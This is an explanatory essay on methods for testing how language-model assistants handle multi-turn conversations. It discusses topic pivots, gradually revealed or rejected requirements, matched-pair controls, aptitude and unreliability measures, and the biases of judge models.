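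Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" before a change of topic raised every model's F1 score. On MSC, Llama's score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and o3's from 0.76 to 0.86. A simulated user that announces each change of topic therefore makes the test easier, and the tester should decide in advance how many changes to announce.

Sinha and colleagues also moved the pivot to different positions between turn 2 and turn 20, and found that F1 fell for most models as the pivot came later. Some of this fall may occur because a later pivot has more refinements before it, which creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a model always detects the pivot but also mislabels 5% of refinements. With three refinements to label, its F1 would be about 0.93, and with 21 it would be about 0.66, although its error rates are the same in both cases. False alarms can't explain the whole fall, because GPT-4o also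 detected fewer of the late pivots.

Some of the labels are debatable too. TopiOCQA's conversations change topic every few turns, so a model may lose precision for correctly reporting a pivot inside one of them. The design also leaves out partial pivots, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. If they had labelled the traveller's first restaurant question as a pivot, the correct selection would have been empty, and an assistant that selected the turn that mentions her diet would have been marked as over-carrying.

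The most important limitation is that nobody scored the answers. A model may list an old message as relevant without using it in its reply, or use one that it doesn't list. The required output also put the answer before the list, so a model without separate reasoning selected the context only after writing its answer.

### Scoring the reply

The more direct method is to check the reply for missing details and for details that it wrongly carries over. Before the test, the tester lists what the reply at each turn must get right and what it must leave out. At turn 8, the recommended flight must have two seats, leave after nine and cost no more than 1,100 euros, and the reply must not apply the old budget or discuss restaurants. Ruling out a flight at 1,050 euros ignores the new budget and applies the old one, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to count it as one error or two.

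The second list should name details, not whole subjects. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) tests how voice assistants respond when a user interrupts with a new question. Its judge fails an answer for "topic bleed", which includes any reference to the earlier subject. This rule works when the new question is unrelated, but at turn 5 it could fail an assistant for remembering that a child is coming to dinner.

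The assistant's earlier replies can also mislead a judge. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) found that a model checking a conversation tends to adopt the assistant's earlier reasoning if that reasoning is in its input. The paper's remedy is to have the model infer what the user wants from the user's messages alone. A tester can prepare the two lists in the same way, and show the judge earlier replies only where the user refers to them, as in "the second flight you suggested".

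Huang and colleagues used reply scoring to estimate how often context pollution occurs in real chats. They had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user messages from 150 conversations, and a language model flagged wrongly carried-over content in 104 of the answers (14.3%). Of the conversations, 39% had at least one such answer. The most common type was *intent override*, in which the model follows an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. For example, when a user asked another model, Qwen3-4B, to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote a new version instead.

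They then replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran the flagged messages from the three most common types. None of the new answers showed the problem, which suggests that length alone was not the cause. But some improvement was to be expected, because replacing the replies also removed any false facts that could have carried over from them. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so some of the flagged messages would probably have received answers without the problem even with the original history. Rerunning them unchanged would have shown how many.

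Tack and colleagues compared what models understood with what they did. They took problems with known answers, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, and invented conversation turns that led up to them. The final request was always the original problem, so the existing answer key still applied. In the earlier turns, the user revealed details gradually, revised them or switched from a related task.

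GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of the maths problems when it received each in a single message. It solved 96.0% when the user revealed details over two further turns, 97.0% with two revisions, and only 87.5% with two switches. In a test of web research, however, revealing details gradually lowered its score from 65% to 46%, while two switches lowered it only to 62%. The results are therefore more mixed than Tack and colleagues suggest when they call the switch consistently the hardest move.

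They also asked GPT 5.1 at the end of each turn what the user now wanted. Its answer was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% of the time with two switches, so some of the errors came from misunderstanding the request. On database questions with switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65%. It scored 75% when every user message came with a correct summary of the current request, and 80% when it received the question on its own. The summaries therefore recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

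### A length limit, a set of tools and a reservation

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested three things an assistant has to manage when conversations wander. Each test had a single-message version and a multi-turn version, and GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each version.

- *A lasting instruction.* The user asks for answers of at most five sentences. After several turns of other conversation, the user asks for something that invites a long answer, such as the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire.
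- *Choosing a tool.* The user mixes requests for weather, news, share prices, recipes, definitions and calculations, and the model must name the right tool for the last one.
- *A changing reservation.* The user books a table while changing details, chatting about other things or mentioning other people's bookings. The model must give the final date, time and number of people.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three commercial models, two of the six open ones, and all nine together.

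| Model | Instruction: single → several turns | Tool: single → several turns | Reservation: single → several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
| All nine | 76 → 40 | 100 → 76 | 98 → 92 |

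Models had far more trouble with the length limit than with the reservation. A reservation has three values that the user states outright, while the limit applies to every reply and the final request makes it harder to follow. The number of turns made no clear difference. Models stayed within the limit in 40% of dialogues with five turns, 15% with eight and 25% with eleven.

Accuracy in choosing a tool fell as a dialogue involved more of them, from 98% with two tools to 64% with five. In one failure, the user asked for Apple's share price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model chose the share-price tool both times. Myung says that larger models lost less accuracy over several turns, but Qwen3-32B did much worse here than Qwen3-8B.

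The single-message version is a useful but loose control. GPT-5 wrote the two versions from separate instructions, so the questions in a pair can differ in wording and difficulty as well as in what comes before them. The instruction for the length-limit dialogues also specifies a topic but doesn't require it to change. The large drop is therefore good evidence that a lasting instruction loses its effect over a conversation, but weaker evidence that topic shifts are the cause.

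Not every long answer is clearly a failure, either. If someone asks for short answers and later for "the whole story of Cinderella in detail" (an example from Myung's instructions to GPT-5), she may well want an exception. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a limit that doesn't conflict with the last request, such as giving prices in euros.

### Changes that the user rejects

In the reversal above, the traveller considers leaving at seven and decides against it. Her request is unchanged, but the conversation now contains a departure time that the assistant must ignore. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks in maths, programming, database queries and calls to software tools.

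In one task, the chatbot must work out how much a chef spent on four bags of onions, at 50 pounds a bag and $1.50 a pound. The user gives this information over several turns (a sharded conversation). After stating the number of bags, the user either continues, asks two clarifying questions about it, or suggests two bags instead of four and then rejects or accepts that suggestion. The table shows average accuracy for eight models in these conversations and, for comparison, on the same tasks given in a single message.

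| What the user does | Right answer | Several turns (%) | Single message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States four bags and carries on | $300 | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Asks two clarifying questions | $300 | 51.0 | – |
| Suggests two bags, then rejects the idea | $300 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Suggests two bags, then accepts the idea | $150 | 49.9 | 85.1 |

The wide gap between the two columns comes mostly from splitting the task across several turns. The effect of a changed request appears within each column. A rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 8.1 points over several turns and by 7.5 points in a single message, so it can reduce accuracy even without a long conversation. Accepted changes also lowered accuracy. The difficulty of the new tasks doesn't explain this drop, since models solved 90.9% of them when the single message gave only the final request ("two bags").

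The clarifying questions are a useful control because they add the same number of turns without suggesting a change. On average, they lowered scores by 4.4 points, more than half of the 8.1 points lost after a rejected suggestion, but the losses varied widely by type of task. In maths, scores fell by about 2 points after the questions and 11 after a rejected suggestion. For database queries, the questions had no effect, while a rejected suggestion lowered scores by about 7 points. In programming, the questions lowered scores more than a rejected suggestion did (12 points compared with 10), and it is unclear why. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 88% to 58% after the questions but only to 81% after a rejected suggestion. The evidence that rejected changes mislead models therefore comes mainly from the maths and database tasks.

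The wrong answers often contained content that the user had rejected or replaced. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 for each of 20 jobs and Jenny earns $0.50. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus but then rejects it. GPT-5.6 Luna used the $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more, instead of $6. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion but failed with it. The rejected content appeared in 446 of these 748 responses (60%). When the user had accepted the change, the old content appeared in 201 of 649 failures (31%). Their automatic check counts any mention, even in an explanation, so these figures are upper limits on how often the outdated content caused the error.

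Repeated changes of mind made the problem worse. In four fairly small open models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for the same number of turns with clarifying questions.

A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, simulated the user. A program inserted the suggestions and decisions about changes word for word, and the model only phrased the remaining facts to fit the conversation. If the model's output failed a format check, the program sent the prepared text instead. This prevented the model from accepting a change that it should have rejected.

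Chen and colleagues inspected 2,345 of the simulated user's messages, from 500 conversations. Of the 2,317 messages that were supposed to deliver a piece of the task, 2,284 (98.6%) did. All 2,345 were judged to suit the assistant's previous reply, which suggests that this criterion was easy to meet. The assistant needed every piece of the task, so if the 33 failures each occurred in a different conversation, they would have affected 6.6% of the conversations. The missing information would lower scores somewhat in every version of the test, but it could explain the differences between versions only if the failures were more common in some than in others.

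### Writing a matched pair

A tester can isolate the effect of a pivot by asking exactly the same question after two conversation histories, one that makes it a change of subject and one that doesn't. For the traveller, the question could be "Do Irish citizens need a visa for Turkey?"

| | With a pivot | Without a pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Three about flights | Three about passports |
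| Last message | The visa question | The visa question |
| Right answer | The visa rule, without flights or diet | The same |

The two histories should have the same number of turns and about the same length. Both should contain correct replies prepared in advance, as in MT-Bench-101. The replies about passports must not mention visas, because that would reveal the answer.

Researchers disagree about what the history without a pivot should be. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, compared answers after a switch with answers to the same question on its own. The effect went both ways. After six turns of classifying film reviews, GPT-4's accuracy on algebra questions fell by 9% relative to its accuracy without a history, while Mistral-7B's rose by 12%. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, object that this mixes the effect of the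 switch with the effect of having any history at all. They use an equally long history of the same task instead, and define the cost of switching as

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{E_{\text{switch}} - E_{\text{same}}}{E_{\text{same}}},$$

where $E$ is the score after each kind of history. Their control has a weakness of its own. Correct answers to similar questions serve as examples, so part of the measured cost may be the loss of that help.

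Running all three versions separates the effect of losing a related history from the effect of adding unrelated text. Suppose a tester writes 100 visa and travel questions of this kind, and the assistant answers 94 correctly after a related history, 90 with no history and 85 after a pivot. The score is 9 points lower after a pivot than after a related history. Losing the related history accounts for 4 of those points, and the unrelated text accounts for the other 5.

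The tester should also compare the answers pair by pair. For example, suppose the assistant gets 82 questions right after both histories, 12 only without the pivot, 3 only with it, and 3 after neither. Only the 15 pairs with different results help show whether the pivot had an effect. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which Myung used.

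Testing a return to an earlier topic needs a different pair of conversations, because "Which flight should I book?" makes no sense without a history. Both versions begin with the traveller's requirements for the flights. The first continues with three turns about visas and restaurants. The second continues with three more questions about flights, such as whether there is a meal on board, that add no requirements. The assistant's prepared replies in the second version must not repeat the number of seats, the departure time or the budget, because these reminders would make the change of topic seem more harmful than it is.

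## Separating losses due to the conversation from the difficulty of the task

The matched pairs for pivots keep the question fixed and change only the history. Many tests of longer conversations lack this control. Their scores fall from one turn to the next, but later questions are often harder than the first, so the scores might have fallen just as far if the user had asked each question in a new chat.

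Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, collected conversations between patients and verified physicians from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five models answered the patient's opening question and then the follow-ups in 238 of these conversations, each with its own earlier replies in the history. A judge model compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the opening question, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3.

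Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' replies. If the models' earlier mistakes had caused the later ones, the swap should have raised their scores. Haiku's score on the second follow-up rose by 3.6 points, but GPT-5's dropped to 50.0. They conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure difficulty directly. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so GPT-5 may have copied the short style and left out warnings that the judge required. By their calculation, difficulty explains 156% of GPT-5's drop, so the swap must have done something besides removing errors.

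A direct control would be to rewrite each follow-up as a self-contained question that includes everything the patient had written so far, and ask it in a new chat. If GPT-5 also scored 59 on those questions, the conversation would not have lowered its score.

The same doubt applies to runs of errors. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after another wrong answer, and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Its errors may cause later ones, but a difficult medical case would also produce this pattern, because all the questions about it are difficult.

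### One task in three forms

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, avoid the problem by giving the same task with and without a conversation. One of their tasks is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. They cut the problem into five shards, roughly as follows:

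1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The assistant receives the original problem in one message, the five shards as a list in one message, or the shards one at a time from a simulated user. The list tests whether rewording the problem as shards makes it harder. If an assistant does well with the original and the list but badly when the shards come one at a time, the rewording can't be the reason.

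The example also shows how a conversation can mislead an assistant. After the fourth message, "three hours" is a reasonable answer. The assistant has to give up that answer, which it has already defended, to solve the problem correctly after the fifth message.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it, revealing at most one per turn. Whenever a reply contains an answer, a program scores that answer. The conversation ends with a correct answer or when the shards run out, and the highest-scoring answer counts. This rule favours the conversation over a single message because it allows several attempts instead of one.

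A language model made the shards. Laban and colleagues kept a set of shards only if scores with the shards given as a list, both in the original order and shuffled, were at least 80% of the score with the whole task. They then read and edited every set by hand.

They tested 15 models on about 600 instructions from six kinds of task, with ten runs of each version, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

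| Task | Whole | List | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 4.9% lower with the list than with the whole task, and 39% lower over several turns. The conversation therefore accounts for most of the loss, but not always all of it. GPT-4.1 lost 24 points on Python functions over several turns, and a third of that loss already appeared with the list.

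More turns aren't enough to cause a loss. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate German documents, giving them two new sentences in each message. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it got the whole document at once and 40.9 over several turns. Each new sentence can be translated without changing the earlier translations, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

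An average can't show whether an assistant does somewhat worse every time or fails badly on some runs. Laban and colleagues therefore run each instruction $N$ times and calculate two more figures from the scores $S = \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}$. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, a measure of how well the assistant does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

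$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Suppose an assistant writes the same summary ten times in each version, and its sorted scores are:

- Whole: 70, 70, 72, 74, 75, 75, 76, 78, 80, 80
- Over several turns: 20, 20, 30, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 75, 75

The average falls from 75 to 50. Aptitude falls only from 80 to 75, while unreliability rises from $80 - 70 = 10$ to $75 - 20 = 55$. The assistant's good runs are almost as good in conversation as without one, but they are much rarer.

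The 15 models showed a similar pattern. When they received the task through a conversation instead of all at once, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47.

Part of this split follows from the definitions. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. If an assistant solves such a task in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is also 100. A fall from ten successes to five therefore counts entirely as unreliability, and a fall from eight to two changes neither figure. (Pass^k, which requires every run to succeed, would register both.)

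Splitting the score into aptitude and unreliability still shows whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 60% of its runs on ten tasks. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, for an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine tasks six or seven times out of ten and the other one never, for an aptitude and unreliability of 90. The results look more like the second case, so Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one, with all their requirements in the first message.

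Reducing the randomness of the model's word choice doesn't make it reliable over several turns. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the whole task at once. Over several turns, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, or to 29.7 when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

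### Newer models

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) made the same kind of comparison on 627 instructions with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower in conversation than on the whole task by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on whole tasks but lost more in conversation than Luna.

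These gaps are differences between scores, while the 39% and 33% are relative to the score on the whole task. Even in the same units, results depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o's average score over the six tasks fell by about 28 points in the 2025 test and by 19 in this one. I would not read much into a change of a few points between two studies, or into the difference between 39% and 33%.

### Taking away the assistant's own replies

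Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the assistant's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final reply again. The average score rose from .550 to .577, which recovered roughly a seventh of the average gap of about .186 between whole tasks and conversations.

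This small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by .223 for calls to software tools and fell by .133 for Python functions, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it has faults. Four of the models improved overall, while DeepSeek's score fell by .149. On the tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

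Shorter histories can't explain the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply raised scores by .068, while using the word once raised them by .069.

Some of the rescued answers might have been right on any second try. To check this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done worse than when given the whole task, and had it rewrite the final reply with and without its own earlier replies in the history. It scored .358 higher without them. Its earlier replies therefore lowered its scores in these conversations, but conversations chosen for their poor results have little room to get worse, so the figure can't be used to estimate the average effect.

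They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had poor results. Of these replacements, 31.5% improved the final score, 10.8% lowered it and 57.6% made no difference. How far the reply was from the end had almost no relation to the effect, so a rule based on position, such as deleting the oldest replies, would not single out the harmful ones.

Huang and colleagues similarly found that, in real chats, replacing all the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries mostly preserved the quality of its later ones. In both experiments the user's later messages stayed the same, although a real user who received "Acknowledged" four times in a row would probably write something else.

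### When rewording causes the loss

The list version matters most when other software processes the user's words before the model replies. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested assistants that search a collection of documents at each turn. They cut 750 questions, each requiring facts from several documents, into shards and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched those of the correct answer.

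When the search used all the user's messages so far, scores fell by 11.7% on average. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. The table divides the loss between rewording (whole to list) and the conversation (list to several turns). A minus sign means the score improved.

| Search method | Points lost to rewording | Points lost to the conversation | Total |
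|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Across all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, more than the total loss of 5.1. Without the list version, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of conversation.

The BM25 results show how this happens. With the original question, BM25 found 45.6% of the passages needed for the answer, but with the list it found only 18.6%, because the looser wording of the shards matched the wrong documents. Over several turns, it searched again after each message and found 35.3% in total, which made up for part of the loss caused by the shards.

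Answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower even when both the conversation and the whole question had led to all the necessary passages. The small figures in the conversation column therefore combine a gain from repeated searches with a loss in using what those searches found.

### Training a model on its own better answers

A model that can solve a task from a list but not over several turns must have the necessary knowledge and skill. Chen, Wu and Leskovec used this to train five small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Found in Conversation* (2026). They first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail instead of guessing. Then they trained this new version so that, after a conversation, it assigned each word of the final answer a probability similar to the one the original model assigned when given the shards as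 a list.

Phi-4, the largest of the five, had solved 89.4% of the maths problems from a list and 61.2% over several turns. Training raised the second figure to 82.4%. The share of the gap that it closed is

$$\frac{82.4 - 61.2}{89.4 - 61.2} \approx 75\%.$$

This was the lowest share of the five, and the two Llama models closed the gap completely. The smallest model's score on the list version fell by 7.6 points as a result.

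The experiment also gives better evidence about the effect of early answers, because it kept the problems the same. Laban and colleagues had found that conversations averaged 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth, but the problems that lead a model to answer early may differ from the others. Training Llama 3.1 8B to wait raised its score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage of training raised it to 71.7%. Answering too early therefore explains part of the loss, but a model that waits can still fail to combine the pieces of information it was given.

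The training conversations were generated the same way as the test conversations, with a cooperative user who reveals one fact at a time and never changes her mind, so the models may have learned this format in addition to a more general skill. In a small further test where the user gave false values and later corrected them, one trained model did about as well as with the usual user. The main test has only about 100 problems, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on the largest models.

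### Do people talk in shards?

Real users don't hand out one fact per message until the task is complete. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) accept this in the conference version of their work and call their method a "controlled underspecification stress test", not a measurement of natural dialogue. They defend the design by noting that they edited each shard to be something a user might plausibly write, and that the simulated user picks a shard that answers the assistant's question if it has asked one. They also argue that real conversations are harder, because people misunderstand, give up or never mention a necessary detail.

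The paper's best evidence that the loss doesn't depend on an unnaturally slow user is an experiment that cut each of 31 instructions into two shards, then three, and so on up to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction and 49 with only two shards. The paper's claim that the number of shards makes little difference seems too strong, since unreliability was 71 with eight. All 31 instructions were also unusually complex, because they had to be divisible into eight parts, so splitting a simpler request in two might not cause a loss.

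There is good evidence that people leave things out at the start. *PersonaForge* (2026), which analyses 16,000 sessions with AI agents, reports that users rarely give a complete specification in their first message. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which paid annotators had complete instructions to pass on through a chat, but conveyed everything only 34% of the time.

The test shows that spreading information over several turns can cause large losses, but it doesn't measure how large they are for an average user. Laban and colleagues' belief that real losses are larger than 39% is much less certain. A person who needs five hours and reads "three hours" may correct the mistake, while the simulated user is instructed to reveal the next shard. People also often put several requirements in one message.

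A more technical objection is that the list contains the original shards, while the assistant in the conversation reads the simulator's version of them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that the simulator sometimes changes a condition or leaves out a necessary detail. To catch these errors, GPT-5 checked whether the user's messages in each failed conversation contained enough information to solve the task. Laban and colleagues had inspected a sample of conversations by hand and found errors that disadvantaged the assistant in less than 2% of them.

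A test can also check each message as it is written. The test in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* requires the simulator to state which shard each message reveals, and makes it reveal one after several replies without a new shard. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) uses another model to calculate the share of shards the user revealed and to look for information that was in none of them.

### The flight question in five versions

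The traveller's flight request can be tested the same way. The whole request is "Which flight from Dublin to Istanbul should I book in May for me and my six-year-old, leaving after nine, for up to 1,100 euros?" Its shards are the question, the route, the month, the child, the departure time and the budget. The test leaves out the earlier budget of 900 euros because a shard can only add information, not replace it. It also leaves out visas and restaurants, because including them would mix the effect of changing the subject with that of gradual disclosure.

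Suppose a tester writes 100 such requests, runs each one ten times and gets these invented scores:

| What the assistant receives | Correct (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request | 92 | – |
| The shards as a list | 90 | −2, from making the shards |
| The simulator's messages as a list | 86 | −4, from the simulator's wording |
| The same messages over several turns | 70 | −16, from the conversation |
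| The same, with earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged" | 75 | +5, from removing the assistant's own replies |

The assistant loses 22 points between the whole request and the conversation, and 16 of them are due to the conversation. Without the third row, the tester would have attributed 20 to the conversation. In the third row, a message like "yes, both of us" makes no sense in a list without the question it answers. The tester can add the assistant's question in brackets, as long as it contains no facts that the traveller hasn't confirmed.

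## Scoring transcripts and estimating error

The percentages in the flight example depend on whether each recommended flight is judged to meet the traveller's requirements. If the flights come from a fixed list, a program can check this by looking up each flight and comparing it with the requirements. The check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

Free text is harder to check. A search for "1,100" misses "eleven hundred euros", and a search for the outdated "900" flags a reply that correctly says the limit is no longer 900. Asking for an answer with a fixed form, such as a flight number, avoids most of these problems.

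When an exact check won't work, a judge can answer a yes-or-no question about one earlier detail. The question should state the detail ("The user is vegetarian. Does the suggested restaurant suit her?") so the judge doesn't have to find it. MultiChallenge's judge agreed with people far more often when it had such a question. *Locomo-Plus* also found high agreement between its judge and two human annotators, and replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o as the judge changed the scores only slightly. A vague question leaves more for the judge to decide, which is probably why MemUse's two judges accepted such different shares of the same replies.

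Some faults, such as asking too many questions or repeatedly bringing up the child, need a graded rubric for the whole conversation. Each grade needs a description, such as "2: asks twice for something the user has already answered". The tester should write the rubric before seeing any transcripts and keep it fixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became more consistent when they wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair of answers.

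A judge can also pick the better of two conversations instead of grading each one. The two tasks require somewhat different skills from the judge. Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judge models by how well they did at each task, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

### How much of the conversation the judge sees

A judge who sees only one turn misses the grill house, so a *sliding window* also shows the judge the most recent turns. In *Multi-Turn LLM Evaluation in 2026*, Ip suggests three to five turns for most uses, and ten or more for complex research conversations. Even five is too few for the Istanbul trip, because at turn 8 the judge would see only turns 3 to 7 as context. Those turns include the departure time and the new budget but not the child, so the judge would accept a fare for one person.

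The whole transcript contains everything the judge needs, but it takes longer to read. Judging each of eight replies with its full history means reading 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 turns instead of eight. Ip, who created the testing library DeepEval, warns that judges become less reliable as their input grows. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested audio models as safety judges on spoken dialogues of three to ten turns, also found that detection varied widely with the turn that contained the fault.

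For each reply, a tester who planted the facts can give the judge the user's message and a list of the facts that apply at that point, however old they are. This is better than giving the judge a window of recent turns. One separate reading of the full transcript can then check for repetition and other patterns.

### DeepEval's knowledge retention score

DeepEval includes a ready-made score for context retention, which the testing platform Galtea has also adopted. DeepEval's *Knowledge Retention* describes how it works. By default, a language model (GPT-5.4, unless the tester chooses another) first extracts the facts that the user stated. The same model then decides, for each of the assistant's replies, whether it shows an inability to recall one of them. DeepEval calls this a knowledge attrition. The score is

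$$\text{knowledge retention} = \frac{\text{replies without an attrition}}{\text{all replies}},$$

and the default pass mark is 0.5.

Suppose the assistant suggests the grill house at turn 5 and the fish restaurant at turn 6, and rules out the flight at 1,050 euros at turn 8. If the judge catches all three mistakes, the conversation passes with a score of 5/8, or 0.63, even though both restaurant suggestions and the final advice on flights were wrong. If the traveller had also asked twelve visa questions that required no memory, the same three mistakes would have given a score of 17/20, or 0.85. The score therefore depends on how many replies needed no memory. A strict mode avoids this by giving 0 to any conversation with an attrition.

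The score also leaves out several faults:

- The model extracts facts only from the user's messages, so an assistant that contradicts its own earlier suggestion loses nothing.
- The visa reply with tips on vegetarian food gets full marks, because the assistant has remembered the diet.
- The procedure has no separate step for facts that change. If the extracted list contains both 900 and 1,100 euros, a correct reply at turn 8 could look like a contradiction of turn 1.

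The grill house is also harder for the judge to catch than the documentation's main example, a chatbot that asks again for something the user has already told it, because the judge has to infer that the restaurant doesn't suit a vegetarian.

Scores from different modes are not comparable, even when they have the same name. In one alternative mode, a model called Jev reads the whole conversation and answers three questions. The score is then a weighted average of its answers rather than a share of replies.

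For a test with planted facts, a better denominator is the number of replies in which a fact mattered. In the example, the assistant would score zero out of two on the diet.

### What judge models miss and what they favour

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks with human reading for a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, human review found nine recurring faults, and the automatic check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review found 23 faults, and the automatic check had flagged nothing. Many of the faults involved several turns. In one scenario, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then confirms "my order", and the chatbot has to remember which order that is.

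Across 220 conversations, the judge model wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the confirmation of an order. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of these notes under brand voice. The rubric also had no effect on whether a conversation passed, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed conditions. The low catch rate is therefore good evidence that a memory test needs a category for memory faults and a pass rule that uses it, but weak evidence that judge models can't follow a conversation.

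Tang and colleagues tested the judges more directly. Each judge had to pick the better of two conversations, find the turn with the planted flaw, and name the type of flaw. Weak judges tended to label every flaw as evasion, and the worst of them chose that label 42 percentage points too often.

The results also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, it ranked second among the 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a judge could not favour its own writing over a rival's because one model wrote both conversations in each pair. Each model may instead be better at recognising flaws in its own writing.

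*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own transcripts over those of rival models. Eight models each played a doctor in conversations with 200 simulated patients, then ranked the anonymous transcripts. The measure of bias is the average rank that the other seven judges gave a conversation, minus the rank that its own model gave it. For example, if the others ranked a conversation 4.6 on average and its own model ranked it fourth, the bias is 0.6. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew from two to eight messages.

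This method compares judges' verdicts on the same transcript, so a model doesn't appear biased merely because its conversations are good. Counting how often a judge ranks its own model first would not separate bias from quality. However, the judge that disagrees with the other seven could occasionally be right, and the physicians' review of the rankings was incomplete.

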